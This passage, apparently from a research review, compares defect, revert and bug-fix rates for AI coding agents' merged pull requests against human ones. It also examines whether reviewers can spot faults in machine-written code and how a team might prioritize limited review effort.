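| GitHub Copilot | about 3.3% (with Devin) | 12.5% |
| Devin | about 3.3% (with Copilot) | 14.5% |
| People | 4.6% | 11.5% |
| Claude Code | 9.5% | 10.5% |

The figure for Copilot and Devin is their combined rate, calculated from the 2.9% rate for all five agents.

The smell and revert columns don't rise together, as they should if smells predicted reverts. Claude Code had about twice the human smell rate but a similar revert rate. Cursor had the lowest smell rate, yet developers reverted its changes as often as human changes. Only Codex had low rates of both. Devin and Copilot together had fewer smells than people, but Devin had the highest revert rate.

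Some of these rates are based on very few cases. Claude Code's 9.5% represents about 23 pull requests, and its revert rate comes from 28 reverts. The 95% interval for its odds of a revert ranges from 40% below the human level to 36% above it.

The structural measures don't predict trouble any more clearly. Claude Code's additions had the deepest nesting and the most branches per line, but its revert rate was not higher. Codex added fewer overlong lines and "TODO" notes than people did, and had fewer reverts.

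Kraishan also measured churn, as the number of later commits to the most-changed file for every 100 lines in the pull request. Claude Code's median was 0.5, compared with 5.3 for people. Almost the whole gap comes from pull request size, since Claude Code's median pull request changed 495 lines and the human median was 52. Without dividing by size, the difference was negligible.

The human baseline is also an imperfect match for the agent data. Only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests came from the 810 shared repositories, but the revert rates cover all merged agent pull requests, whichever repository they came from. Codex's low revert rate may partly reflect the other projects it worked in.

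### What six averages can and can't show

Like Sabra and colleagues' averages for five models, these rates don't show which individual items failed. At Claude Code's rates, 95 of 1,000 pull requests would have a code smell and developers would revert 105. If 40 pull requests were in both groups, those with a smell would be reverted at about four times the overall rate, a lift of 4. If only 10 were in both, the lift would be about 1, meaning that pull requests with a smell were reverted no more often than average.

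Comparing the agents with each other doesn't solve this. As with the models on LiveCodeBench, the pattern between agents could be the opposite of the pattern within each one. This could happen, for instance, if users gave safer work to the agent whose code has the most smells.

The averages do limit how many reverts the smells could catch. If the pull requests that Kraishan scanned resemble the merged ones, flagging every change with a smell would catch at most 14% of reverted Cursor changes (1.6 of every 11.4) and at most 40% of reverted human changes. It would catch that many only if every change with a smell was reverted.

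To settle the question, a researcher would have to record whether each merged pull request had a smell and whether developers reverted it, then compare changes of similar size from the same agent and repository. Kraishan already has both facts for many of the same pull requests. About 280 of the scanned pull requests had a smell, and at the overall merge rate about 200 of those would have been merged. Developers reverted about 8% of all merged changes, so 16 reverts among the 200 would mean a lift of 1, and 33 would mean a lift of 2. That difference is large enough to detect across the whole collection, but not for each agent separately.

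### Tracing bug fixes back to agents' changes

Developers fix most faults instead of reverting the whole change. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, studied both fixes and reverts, using an archive of more than 180 million repositories. They used a rough version of SZZ, tracing bug fixes made by people back to the previous commit to the same file. They then divided the agent's share of those earlier commits by its share of all commits in the project. A ratio below 1 means that the agent's commits came before bug fixes less often than expected by chance.

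| | Revert rate relative to people | Commits just before a bug fix, relative to chance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| OpenHands | 1.34 | 0.38 |
| Aider | 0.18 | 0.56 |

OpenHands looks worse than people in the first column and much better than chance in the second, so whether an agent looks good or bad can depend on which outcome is used.

The second column probably makes all three agents look better than they are, because it includes only fixes made by people, and agents often fix their own code. Agents and people may also work mostly in different files. A person's fix would then usually follow another person's commit, regardless of who writes more bugs.

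In 99% of the 357 cases that Khosravani and Mockus checked, their shortcut and ordinary line-by-line SZZ gave the same answer about whether an agent or a person was responsible. But line-by-line SZZ attributed only 1.1% of the cases to an agent, so a method that always picked a person would have matched it almost as often.

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, made a more balanced comparison. They divided the period of agent use in each of several hundred popular Python repositories into quarters, and sampled equal numbers of merged pull requests from agents and humans in each quarter, 2,275 of each in total. SZZ traced bugs to slightly fewer of the agents' pull requests than the humans' in all four quarters. The difference was statistically significant only in the last quarter, and the effect size was negligible.

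A real difference could be larger than that, because the study's SZZ tool had a precision of 0.39 and a recall of 0.67 in an earlier evaluation. Suppose 100 of 1,000 human changes and 50 of 1,000 agent changes introduced bugs. If the tool had that precision and recall on the human changes, and the same rates of missed bugs and false alarms on the agent changes, it would flag about 172 human changes and 144 agent changes, so a reduction of one half would appear as a reduction of about one sixth.

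The share of agents' pull requests blamed for bugs fell between the second and third quarters. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues suggest that reviewers had learned to check agents' work or that the agents had improved. A simpler explanation is that people had less time to find and fix bugs in the later changes before data collection ended in November 2025.

### A study that points the other way

Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, found that agents' code needed more repairs than human code. They tracked the lines that each commit added in 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026, and classified the purpose of each later commit that changed them. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of the agents' lines and 2.7% of the human ones. After adjusting for the repository and the type of file, the agents' rate was 51% higher, with a 95% interval from 6%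 to 116%. Their revert rate also looked higher, but the interval was too wide to be sure. Khosravani and Mockus excluded fixes made by agents, which matters a great deal because agents made nearly half of the bug fixes to agent-written lines in Xia and Miller's data.

Here the warnings and the outcomes agree. The agents' commits introduced 14% more Semgrep findings per line than people's, and 51% more of the most serious kind. This is what one would expect if warnings predicted trouble, but it compares only two groups, so it has the same weakness as Kraishan's averages. Xia and Miller ran Semgrep before and after every commit and know which lines later needed fixing, so they could check whether the flagged commits were the ones that needed repair. Their analysis instead compares commits by who wrote them.

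Other results are also split. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) followed 648,959 lines from 2,794 merged pull requests and counted changes made for any reason. When each pull request counted equally, developers changed the agents' lines at a 17% lower rate than human lines in the same repositories. When each line counted equally, a few very large pull requests dominated and the difference was no longer significant. The paper also cites a study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues in which a fix followed 3.68% of agents' pull requests within 30 days, compared with 2.34% of people's.

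These studies used different agents, periods, units and outcomes, so they don't flatly contradict each other. But they leave it unclear whether agents' merged changes cause more trouble than people's, let alone which agent changes cause trouble.

### What the outcomes leave out

Agents and people get different work. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that developers use agents mainly for repetitive, well-structured tasks, which probably carry less risk. The mix of tasks in a sample also depends on how researchers find the agent's work. When Khosravani and Mockus sorted Devin's changes by type, fixes made up 27% of its pull requests but 46% of its direct commits.

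For some agents, one of these two sources has very little data. Claude Code appears in 850,157 commits in one of their snapshots but only 5,137 pull requests in AIDev, the collection that Kraishan, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, and Rahman and colleagues all used. Codex, by contrast, appears in 814,522 pull requests and only 843 commits. Kraishan's 459 Claude Code pull requests may therefore not reflect how developers normally use it.

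Maintainers also filter changes when they decide what to merge. In Kraishan's data, they merged 83% of Codex's pull requests but only 43% of Copilot's, so the merged Copilot changes had passed a stricter selection. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' attempts to fix slow code and found that the best predictor of a merge was how the repository had treated agents' earlier pull requests, so selection doesn't depend purely on quality. If reviewers reject changes because they look bad, the merged changes that still have smells will be the ones a reviewer had reason to trust. A smell could then predict defects well among submitted changes but poorly among merged ones.

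Reverts are a rough measure of failure. A developer who fixes a faulty function by rewriting it leaves no revert, and *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) notes that such signals can also come from a redesign or restructuring with no defect involved. Kraishan's definition also counts commits that undo somebody else's change to the same file, so files that many people edit will show more reverts whoever wrote the change under study. This may help explain why the human revert rate is 11.5% in that study but between 0.9% and 1.6% in Khosravani and Mockus's, though they counted commits instead of pull requests.

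A 90-day window is also short. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, collected 212 pairs of pull requests in which the second fixed a defect the first had introduced. The median gap between the two was 88 days and the longest was more than three years, so a 90-day window would have missed nearly half of these defects.

One of their examples shows that such a defect may have little to do with untidy code. A contributor to the Python testing tool Pytest changed how it recognizes a virtual environment, a folder that holds a project's own copies of its libraries. The new version looked for Python's standard marker file. It passed its tests and review, but environments made with the package manager conda had no such file, so Pytest began collecting test files from installed libraries. Users reported the problem 23 days after the merge. A reviewer would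 have needed to know how conda works to foresee it.

### Agents hidden in the human group

These comparisons all depend on knowing who wrote the code. Researchers usually identify an agent by its account name or by a line it adds to the commit message, which users can turn off. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5.0% of the pull requests labeled human in AIDev contain explicit signs of an agent. The real share is probably higher, since this count misses agent-written code whose developers removed that line.

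Human-written code is also sometimes attributed to agents. Rahman and colleagues audited 325 merged pull requests attributed to agents and judged 67% to be entirely the agent's work. Another 22% mixed agent and human changes, and in 6% people had written all the substantive code.

As in Mao and colleagues' comparison, such errors make the two groups look more alike. If unlabeled agent code needs fixes as often as labeled agent code and makes up 5% of the "human" lines, the true difference would be about 55%, rather than the 51% that Xia and Miller found. If it makes up 30%, the true difference would be about 93%. In a test of the heuristics, the same mixing would make a warning that worked well on human code and badly on agent code appear to work moderately well on both.

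Horikawa and colleagues tried to identify unsigned agent commits by their content, using 7.8 million commits from 1,226 repositories. They removed the signatures and trained detectors on the code and the rest of the message. Agents wrote about 6% of the commits in the test. The most precise detector found half of the agents' commits, but only 33% of the commits it flagged were labeled as agents'. Some of its apparent false alarms may be unsigned agent commits, but nobody can tell which, so researchers can't use a detector like this to remove agent commits from the human group.

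Older human code avoids the contamination but is out of date as a baseline. Horikawa and colleagues found that people's own commits have changed since 2021, with longer messages and more changed lines per file. Researchers must either accept that mismatch or use current code, which contains an unknown amount of agent code.

### Which inputs still mean something

Some inputs to just-in-time defect prediction apply to agents better than others. Kamei and colleagues' model uses 14 metrics, which *Raise or Check?* (2026) sorts into the five groups below. *ReDef* (2025) reports that later models add other cues, such as how recently the author worked on the code and the content of the commit message.

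| Input | What it measures for a person | What changes for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Lines added and deleted | Same meaning, but different typical values |
| Diffusion | How many files and subsystems the change touches | Same meaning |
| Purpose | Whether the change fixes a defect | Same meaning, but the message is a less reliable guide |
| History | Earlier changes to the same files | Mostly the same, though counts of past authors become unclear |
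| Experience | How well the author knows the project | No clear meaning |

The simplest problem is with commit size, which varies by author. In Horikawa and colleagues' data, the median Claude Code commit changed 60 lines, compared with 26 for Copilot and 21 for people. As with complexity, a cut-off tuned on human code would therefore flag a different share of each agent's work.

The length of a commit message can also mislead a model. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for a human one, so a model that learned to treat long messages as a sign of a careful developer or a complicated change would mostly be detecting Claude Code. Rahman and colleagues describe a similar problem with sorting commits by keywords, one of which was "auth", for authentication. When they let keywords match parts of words, "auth" also matched the "Co-authored-by"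 line that agents add. The share of later changes to agents' code that counted as testing or security work rose from 3.9% to 29.7%, although the code was the same.

Experience is the hardest input to replace. An agent's count of earlier commits doesn't measure it, because one account may combine work from many users and several versions of the underlying model, and the agent may not remember any of that work.

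The experience of the person directing the agent may be a better substitute. That person chooses the task and often decides whether to accept the result. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that 77.5% of merged agent pull requests were merged by their submitter, compared with 57.6% of human ones. Someone who knows the code well may catch the agent's mistakes before merging. But when the agent opens the pull request from its own account, the public record may not show who directed it.

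Ownership has the same weakness. Earlier research, which usually measured ownership by the share of changes that one person made, found fewer defects in components with a clear owner. If an agent writes 80% of a component, the component counts as having a strong owner, though perhaps no person on the team understands it. Counting only the people who requested or reviewed the changes would come closer to the original idea of ownership.

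### The nearest published test

Rahman and colleagues came closest to testing such inputs on agents' changes. For each of 6,661 files changed by agents' merged pull requests, they tried to predict at merge time whether any later commit would touch the file before the end of 2025. They trained every model on some repositories and tested it on others.

| | AUC, files changed by agents | AUC, all files |
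|---|---|---|
| File size and number of changes in the previous three months | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Words and phrases in the code | 0.70 | 0.69 |

Two simple numbers predicted trouble better than a model that used the code itself, and they worked at least as well on the agents' files as on the whole collection. This fits older research on human code, where measures of size and history were hard to beat. It is also the best available sign that these two numbers are useful predictors for agents' work too.

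But the outcome measured was any later change, and judging by their messages, only about 36% of the commits that modified the agents' lines were bug fixes. A large file that developers edit every week will probably change again next week, whether or not the agent made a mistake. Later commits touched 80% of the files, so lift couldn't exceed 1.25.

The code was an even weaker guide to which lines would change. Rahman and colleagues ranked the added lines in each file by how much their words had contributed to the model's prediction. Developers later changed 36.7% of the lines in the top tenth, compared with 30.1% of lines picked at random. Picking the longest lines did better, at 39.7%.

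The study also tested predictions of when a file would change. Recent changes to the file were the most useful input, while two measures of the submitter's record in the repository ranked fifth and sixth of eight. This suggests that losing the experience metrics may not hurt prediction much, but the evidence is weak because the timing predictions were only slightly better than guessing.

Xia and Miller tested a classic heuristic at the project level, SonarQube's technical debt index, which estimates how much work it would take to fix a project's maintainability problems. They asked whether agents' lines needed changing more often, relative to people's lines, in projects that started with more debt. Across 177 projects, the estimated effect was in that direction but was not statistically significant. Of the six predictors they tried, only the share of pull requests merged without review was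 significant, and all six together explained just 6% of the variation between projects.

### How a direct test could be run

Most of the data for a direct test already exists. A researcher could start with repositories where agents and people both make frequent changes, such as Xia and Miller's 182, and record each merged change's size, spread across files, complexity and new warnings, along with the recent history of the files it touched. All of these would have to be measured as of the merge. Recording rejected changes too would show how much reviewers had already filtered out.

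The outcome should be a defect traced back to the merged change, instead of a revert or a later edit. The LLM agents described earlier now do this tracing better than SZZ. Risse and Böhme found that a simple version, which gives one agent the full list of candidate commits, matches or beats their more elaborate search, and that even cheap models outperform the older methods. The simple version considers only commits to the files that the fix changed, so it would miss a defect introduced in another file. Lyu and colleagues designed their agent to follow causes across files. People should check a sample of the results for both agent-written and human changes, in case the tracing is less accurate for one group.

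The follow-up should last at least a year. Commits arrive in a stream and their labels come later, as Hesamolhokama and colleagues note, so the model must also learn only from defects that developers had already found at each point in time. Otherwise, the model would have information that no reviewer could have had.

The researcher could then train one model on human changes and another on agents' changes, and test both on later changes by agents. The researcher should compare each model with a ranking by lines changed, using the share of defects found in a fixed number of lines read. If the human-trained model does as well on agents' changes as on people's, the old heuristics carry over. If only the agent-trained model does well, agents' code has different warning signs. If neither model beats the ranking by lines changed, a team would do no worse by sorting its review queue by size.

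Such a test is feasible but needs many changes. If 5% of agents' changes introduced a defect, 4,000 changes would contain about 200 defective ones. That would be enough to distinguish a model that finds 40% of the defects from a line count that finds 30%, but not enough to make the comparison separately for each of five agents.

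## Can human reviewers still spot bad machine-written code by how it looks?

Reviewers say they are warier of machine-written code than of human code, but no published study appears to have measured how well they find its faults. A reviewer's feeling that code looks wrong is also a heuristic, and it may fail when a model can make wrong code look finished. The closest experiments change only who reviewers believe wrote the code. Surveys and project records measure caution and activity rather than accuracy.

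### What reviewers of human code found

Reviewers of human-written code mostly found problems that made it harder to understand or change. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) classified 388 defects from nine industrial reviews of C and C++ code and 371 from 23 student reviews of Java code. Three quarters of the defects were of this kind and had no effect on the software's visible behaviour. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* (Beller and colleagues, 2014) found a similar 75:25 split in more than 1,400 changes that came out of reviews in two projects.

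Mäntylä and Lassenius counted as a defect anything the review team agreed was a departure from quality. Of the 759 defects they counted, about 190 (about 25%) made the program behave wrongly. In an earlier study by Siy and Votta, which Mäntylä and Lassenius cite, 18% of findings were functional faults, 60% were maintainability problems and 22% were false alarms. Without the false alarms, functional faults make up 23% of the findings, close to the 25% in the later study.

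Bacchelli and Bird (2013), in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers at Microsoft and classified 570 comments from real reviews. Finding defects was the top reason people gave for reviewing. But only a small proportion of the comments concerned defects, and those were mainly small, low-level logic errors. The hardest part of a review was understanding the change and its context.

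These shares don't measure what fraction of defects reviewers catch. If the code had many more readability problems than functional faults, reviewers could catch most of the faults and still write three quarters of their comments about readability. Mäntylä and Lassenius quote Boehm and Basili's estimate that reviews catch 60% of a product's defects. That estimate may be based largely on formal inspections, in which a group met to read code line by line, so it may not apply to the quicker reviews that replaced them.

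### Why tidy code could mislead

A person's confusion often shows in their code, but a model can write tidy code based on a wrong idea. For example, a reviewer who recognized the textbook solution that six models gave to the square-bracket task might trust it more because it was familiar.

This could make untidiness a weaker warning sign in two ways. In the invented example below, a reviewer looks closely at every change that seems untidy. Each row has 100 changes, 20 of them defective.

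| | Untidy | Defective among untidy | Lift | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human changes | 30 | 12 | 2 | 60% |
| Machine-written, rarely untidy | 5 | 2 | 2 | 10% |
| Machine-written, untidy for unrelated reasons | 30 | 6 | 1 | 30% |

In the second row, untidiness is as good a sign of a defect as it was in human code, but it is so rare that the reviewer misses 18 of the 20 defects. In the third row, untidiness is as common as it was in human code, but untidy code is no more likely than tidy code to be defective. Warning the reviewer not to trust tidy code would help in the second case. In the third, the reviewer should also stop treating untidy code as suspicious.

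Some evidence suggests that machine-written code has a recognizable look. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (2026) compared human and model solutions to common programming tasks and distinguished them mainly by size, structure and scaffolding. It also argues that these features make the code "feel finished", but this is an interpretation. If nearly all of a model's code has this look, whether or not it works, the look helps reviewers recognize that a model wrote the code but doesn't help them find defects.

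People may not be able to tell machine-written code from human-written code without help. In a laboratory study by Tang and colleagues (2024), described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), 28 participants could not reliably recognize machine-generated code. A reviewer who doesn't know that a model wrote the code can't adjust for its polished appearance.

### Experiments that change the label

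Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment that comes closest to measuring reviewers' accuracy, in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*. They asked 385 participants to review a set of changes and accept or reject a proposed revision to it, which was correct in some cases and incorrect in others. They also varied the complexity of the code and whether a label credited the revision to a person or an AI.

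Participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. Neither the label nor its interaction with complexity had a statistically supported effect, though the label could still have a small one. The complexity result suggests that a high score on the old metrics may mark code where reviewers are likely to approve a mistake, even if it is a poor guide to where the mistakes are.

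But judging one suggested edit is easier than finding an unknown fault in a whole pull request. And because a label doesn't change the code, the experiment can't show whether a model's natural style makes faults harder for reviewers to spot.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, used an eye tracker to study how labeling code as AI-generated affects the way reviewers read it. Each of 32 practitioners reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines. People had written all the code before ChatGPT and Copilot existed, but the researchers labeled some segments as the work of a fictional AI tool. They rotated the labels so that some participants saw a given segment with a label and others saw it without one.

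Participants spent longer looking at labeled code, about 5 extra seconds on a six-line segment that normally took 15, and about 15 extra seconds (60%) on a more complex 25-line segment. The researchers also measured how far the eye jumped between resting points, because shorter jumps usually mean closer reading. The label made no detectable difference to the length of those jumps, although many participants said they had reviewed the labeled code more thoroughly.

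Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers spent more time on the labeled code but didn't scrutinize it more closely. That may be too harsh, because an earlier study they cite found that people who looked longer at buggy code found more bugs. However, the labels included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 participants used it in their review. Reviewers may have spent some of the extra time comparing the code with the prompt, which they couldn't do for unlabeled segments.

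The label also changed what some participants looked for, with twelve saying they applied different criteria to AI code. Those who trusted AI expected its logic to be sound, so they checked style and consistency, while those who distrusted it checked the logic. One game developer said that strange complexity in a person's code probably has a reason, but in AI code it just looks strange.

The researchers planted faults in the files, such as wrong variables and function calls, but did not score whether participants found them. Participants wrote review comments, so someone could probably still count the faults they found. But that count would show only how a label affects detection in human-written code.

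Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, did the reverse and used only machine-written code. They showed 111 master's students and 14 professionals two patches for each of four real vulnerabilities. GPT-4o wrote one patch and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the other, and both passed the relevant tests. After participants chose one, the researchers falsely told them that a person had written one of the two and let them choose again.

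Most participants ignored the information about which patch was supposedly human, but some switched to that patch, and a few admitted the bias. When explaining their choices, participants favored patches that made clear how they fixed the vulnerability, preserved the existing functions and looked easy to install. A model can also explain a wrong patch clearly, so a clear explanation may be an unreliable sign of quality. The experiment measured preferences, not whether participants found faults, so it can't show whether clear explanations misled anyone.

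Older experiments are no more conclusive. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) summarizes one by Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) in which reviewers accepted pull requests slightly less often when they were labeled as machine-written. That experiment had 37 student participants and concerned an automated repair tool from before LLMs. In Tang and colleagues' study, participants who knew that a model had written the code searched more and did better at some validation and repair tasks.

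| Experiment | What differed between conditions | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Complexity, and a human or AI label | Acceptance of correct and incorrect revisions |
| Khojah and colleagues | Whether code had an AI label | Reading time and eye movements |
| Iannone and colleagues | Which patch participants believed a person had written | Whether they changed their choice |
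| Tang and colleagues | Whether participants knew a model had written the code | How they checked and repaired it |
| Huang, Leach and colleagues | A human or machine label | Acceptance and attention |

None of the five compares detection of faults in code that people wrote with detection in code that a model wrote.

### More redundancy and fewer angry comments

The best-known evidence that polish misleads reviewers of real projects comes from *More Code, Less Reuse* (Huang, Jaisri and colleagues, 2026). It found that agents' pull requests repeated more of the project's existing logic than people's did, but reviewers' comments on them were more often neutral or joyful. The paper suggests that reviewers are less careful because the code looks plausible, which hides the redundancy.

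To measure redundancy, they took 617 pull requests from crewAI, an open-source Python project. A model converted every function into a vector, a list of numbers meant to represent what the function does. For each new function f, the researchers calculated its cosine similarity to every existing function g. The score for a pull request P was the highest similarity they found:

R(P) = max over f of [ max over g of cos(v(f), v(g)) ]

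A score of 1 means the vectors of a new function and an existing one point in the same direction. Before scoring, the researchers used a tool to exclude functions that had only been moved or renamed. The average score was 0.287 for agents and 0.153 for people, a statistically significant difference.

Both averages are surprisingly low for a best match against a whole project. Many pull requests may have scored zero because they added no functions. If so, the gap could be partly due to agents adding functions more often. Suppose every pull request with a new function scores 0.57 and every other one scores 0. Agents would average about 0.29 if half of their pull requests added a function, and people about 0.15 if 27% of theirs did, even though the new functions were equally redundant. A pull request with many new functions also has more chances of a close match. Huang and colleagues do not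 adjust for either effect.

The researchers used a classifier that rates text for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and neutrality. They applied it to people's review comments in a larger set of 3,858 Python pull requests and averaged the scores for each pull request. Comments on agents' work scored higher on neutrality, joy and sadness, while comments on people's work scored higher on anger, disgust, fear and surprise. The paper gives no significance test for these differences, and the classifier was trained on general English, in which words like "kill" and "abort" have different meanings than in code review.

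The two results also come from different sets of pull requests, so the study doesn't show that reviewers were pleasant about the redundant ones, which the argument requires. A calm tone could have other causes. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) report in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that people who comment on agents' pull requests are often steering the agent instead of independently reviewing its code. An instruction to a tool would probably sound neutral whether the code was good or bad.

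Redundancy is one problem that reviewers can't detect from the code's appearance. A copied block may look familiar to someone who knows the original, but Huang and colleagues believe that models tend to rewrite existing logic with different names and syntax. Each new function then looks fine in the list of changes, and only someone who knows the rest of the project, or searches it, would notice that it duplicates existing code. The duplicate is not itself a fault, but it can lead to one later if a developer fixes the original and misses the copy.

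Complexity scores wouldn't have helped either. Of 22,311 file pairs from before and after a change, only 11 fell into the high-risk complexity group, six from people and five from agents.

### What reviewers say they do

In surveys, reviewers describe themselves as cautious about AI-authored code. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about human and AI-authored pull requests. About 65% said they had less initial trust in the AI-authored ones, 24% the same and 11% more. About 61% said they required more evidence before approving them.

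| | Human pull requests | AI-authored pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Usually approve once tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Usually approve once they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Block approval while a small doubt remains | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Approve and note the doubt | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Run or inspect tests on difficult logic | 52.1% | 65.0% |
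| Simulate difficult logic mentally | 56.4% | 46.2% |

Two of these rows are hard to reconcile. Respondents were much more likely to cite their own reasoning as what convinced them to approve code when AI had written it, but less likely to say they work through its difficult logic in their heads. They reported using about as many methods to check AI-authored code as human code (2.9 and 3.0 on average). They may have replaced mental simulation with other kinds of reasoning, or described the standard they think they should apply.

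When the researchers asked what makes AI-authored changes harder to approve, 158 people described a difficulty. Of these, 29% mentioned code that, as one put it, "often looks correct but in fact is not". A larger group, 41%, mentioned missing knowledge of the project, such as business rules or earlier design decisions. The question assumed that AI-authored changes are harder to approve, so these percentages don't measure how common either problem is.

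The same team's other paper, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), also reports on 239 people in 31 countries. It appears to use the same survey, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence. Willingness to accept a change fell most for refactoring, where 146 respondents rated AI-authored changes lower than human ones and 21 rated them higher. The researchers treat these differences as upper bounds, since asking about the two kinds of author side by side probably leads people to exaggerate the contrast.

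Caution about refactoring makes sense, because tidier code is no evidence that the program still behaves the same. In Borg and colleagues' experiment, medium-sized models often broke the programs they refactored, although Claude Code rarely did.

Another survey, *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), asked people about code they had an AI write. Only 25% of the 116 respondents said they thoroughly read every line before running it, and all but one had at some point accepted code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. The second figure isn't very informative, since most programmers could probably say the same about code from colleagues.

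The correlations in that survey are more useful. Respondents who said they read code carefully were much less likely to report accepting it because it "looks right" (a rank correlation of −0.68), and they reported accepting code that turned out to be buggy less often (−0.53). This is what one would expect if appearance misleads people who rely on it. But these are self-reports, and people who like to think of themselves as careful may also remember fewer mistakes.

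The same idea appears in practitioners' public writing. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used language models to label 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads by theme, then built a theory of 26 concepts and 67 relationships from them by hand. In the theory, polished code leads to shallower review, though skepticism can offset this. The researchers present these relationships as hypotheses for others to test. Some of the posts may be AI-generated, and all of them show what people argue about review rather than what happens during it.

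### Why caution and behaviour seem to disagree

Records of review activity give mixed evidence on how closely people review machine-written code. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, the same as for human pull requests. They note that Yu and colleagues found the opposite trend within individual reviewers, who approved more and commented less over time. Zhong and colleagues, cited by Rahman and colleagues, found that AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human code. More rounds could mean that reviewers were stricter, or that the first version needed more work.

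Part of the conflict may come from who does the reviewing. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, the developer who had started the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agent pull requests. The equivalent figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. Agent pull requests appear to get independent review more often than human ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less often if not. Submitters also merge most agent pull requests themselves, as noted earlier. So the wary reviewers in the survey may be describing their habits accurately, while many agent changes never reach reviewers like them.

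If careless review lets bad code through, more bug fixes should follow. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) looked for them at a company that had told its developers to double their output. Developers opened a bug-fix pull request within seven days of an AI-labeled pull request 5.3 percentage points more often than after other pull requests. But they also opened a new-feature pull request 4.8 points more often, which suggests that they were busier. After adjusting for this, the study found a difference of 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

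That is mildly reassuring, but the test was crude. It counted only fixes by the same author within one or two weeks, and didn't check whether the fix concerned the same code. Patel and colleagues found that a fix can take months.

Greater caution also doesn't imply better judgement. A reviewer who blocks twice as many changes at random stops twice as many defects, but also delays twice as many good changes and is no better at telling the two apart. The survey's rise in blocking from 19.4% to 43.9% could reflect more indiscriminate blocking, better judgement, or a mix of both.

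An experiment to separate these possibilities would have to show people both human and machine-written code, hide who wrote it, and count the faults they find and the false alarms they raise. The faults should also be ones that the programmers and models made naturally. A researcher who plants an off-by-one error in a model's tidy function can test whether tidiness distracts readers, but not whether a model's own mistakes are harder to see. Until someone runs such an experiment, reviewers' accuracy on machine-written code and the value of their sense that something looks wrong will remain unmeasured.

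## How should limited review effort be spent on agent-written changes?

When agents submit more changes than people can read, a team should first read the code where a fault would do the most harm. The classic heuristics predict defects too weakly to set the review order by themselves. AI reviewers now find many real bugs, but their usefulness for prioritizing changes depends on how often they object to sound ones, which is missing from the best evidence on them.

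### More changes for each reviewer

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* shows how quickly the shortage of reviewers can develop. It followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked for twice as many merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026 the average active developer opened 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90% of them to AI, based on its own labels. The total number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

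The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the total number of pull requests grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were later 310, so the number without human review rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The share with a review in which a person wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%.

The share of pull requests that were reverts did not rise, which is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But the researchers estimate that reverts per developer still rose 1.4-fold, while total pull requests per developer rose 1.8-fold. They also warn that many defects don't lead to a revert, and people may notice fewer faults when they read less of the code.

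Other data also show that many changes get little review. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged pull requests produced jointly by a person and an AI tool received no review or comment from anyone else. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and that the rate for AI pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. It also found that reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines roughly halved from early 2024, even for pull requests with no trace of AI.

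### What a flag is worth

Suppose agents submit 1,000 pull requests, 100 of them defective, and the team has time to read 200.

| How the team picks the 200 | Defective changes it reads | Defective changes it misses |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 20 | 80 |
| From those with a flag whose lift is 1.05 | 21 | 79 |
| From those with a flag whose lift is 2 | 40 | 60 |

With a lift of 1.05, about what security scanners achieved on the RiskyPy programs, the team finds one extra defect. With a lift of 2, the team finds 20 extra, which is well worth having, but it still misses most of the defects.

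The table assumes that the flag marks at least 200 changes. A flag that marks far fewer helps little, even when it is fairly accurate. If a flag with a lift of 2 marks only 50 changes, the team finds 10 defective ones among them and about 14 more by reading 150 others at random, for a total of 24.

Reviewers can also miss a defect in a change they read. If they notice half of the defects in the changes they read, they find 10 with random picks and 20 with the better flag. If they read carefully enough to notice every defect, they would find 20 even with random picks, so in this example better reading helps as much as doubling the lift.

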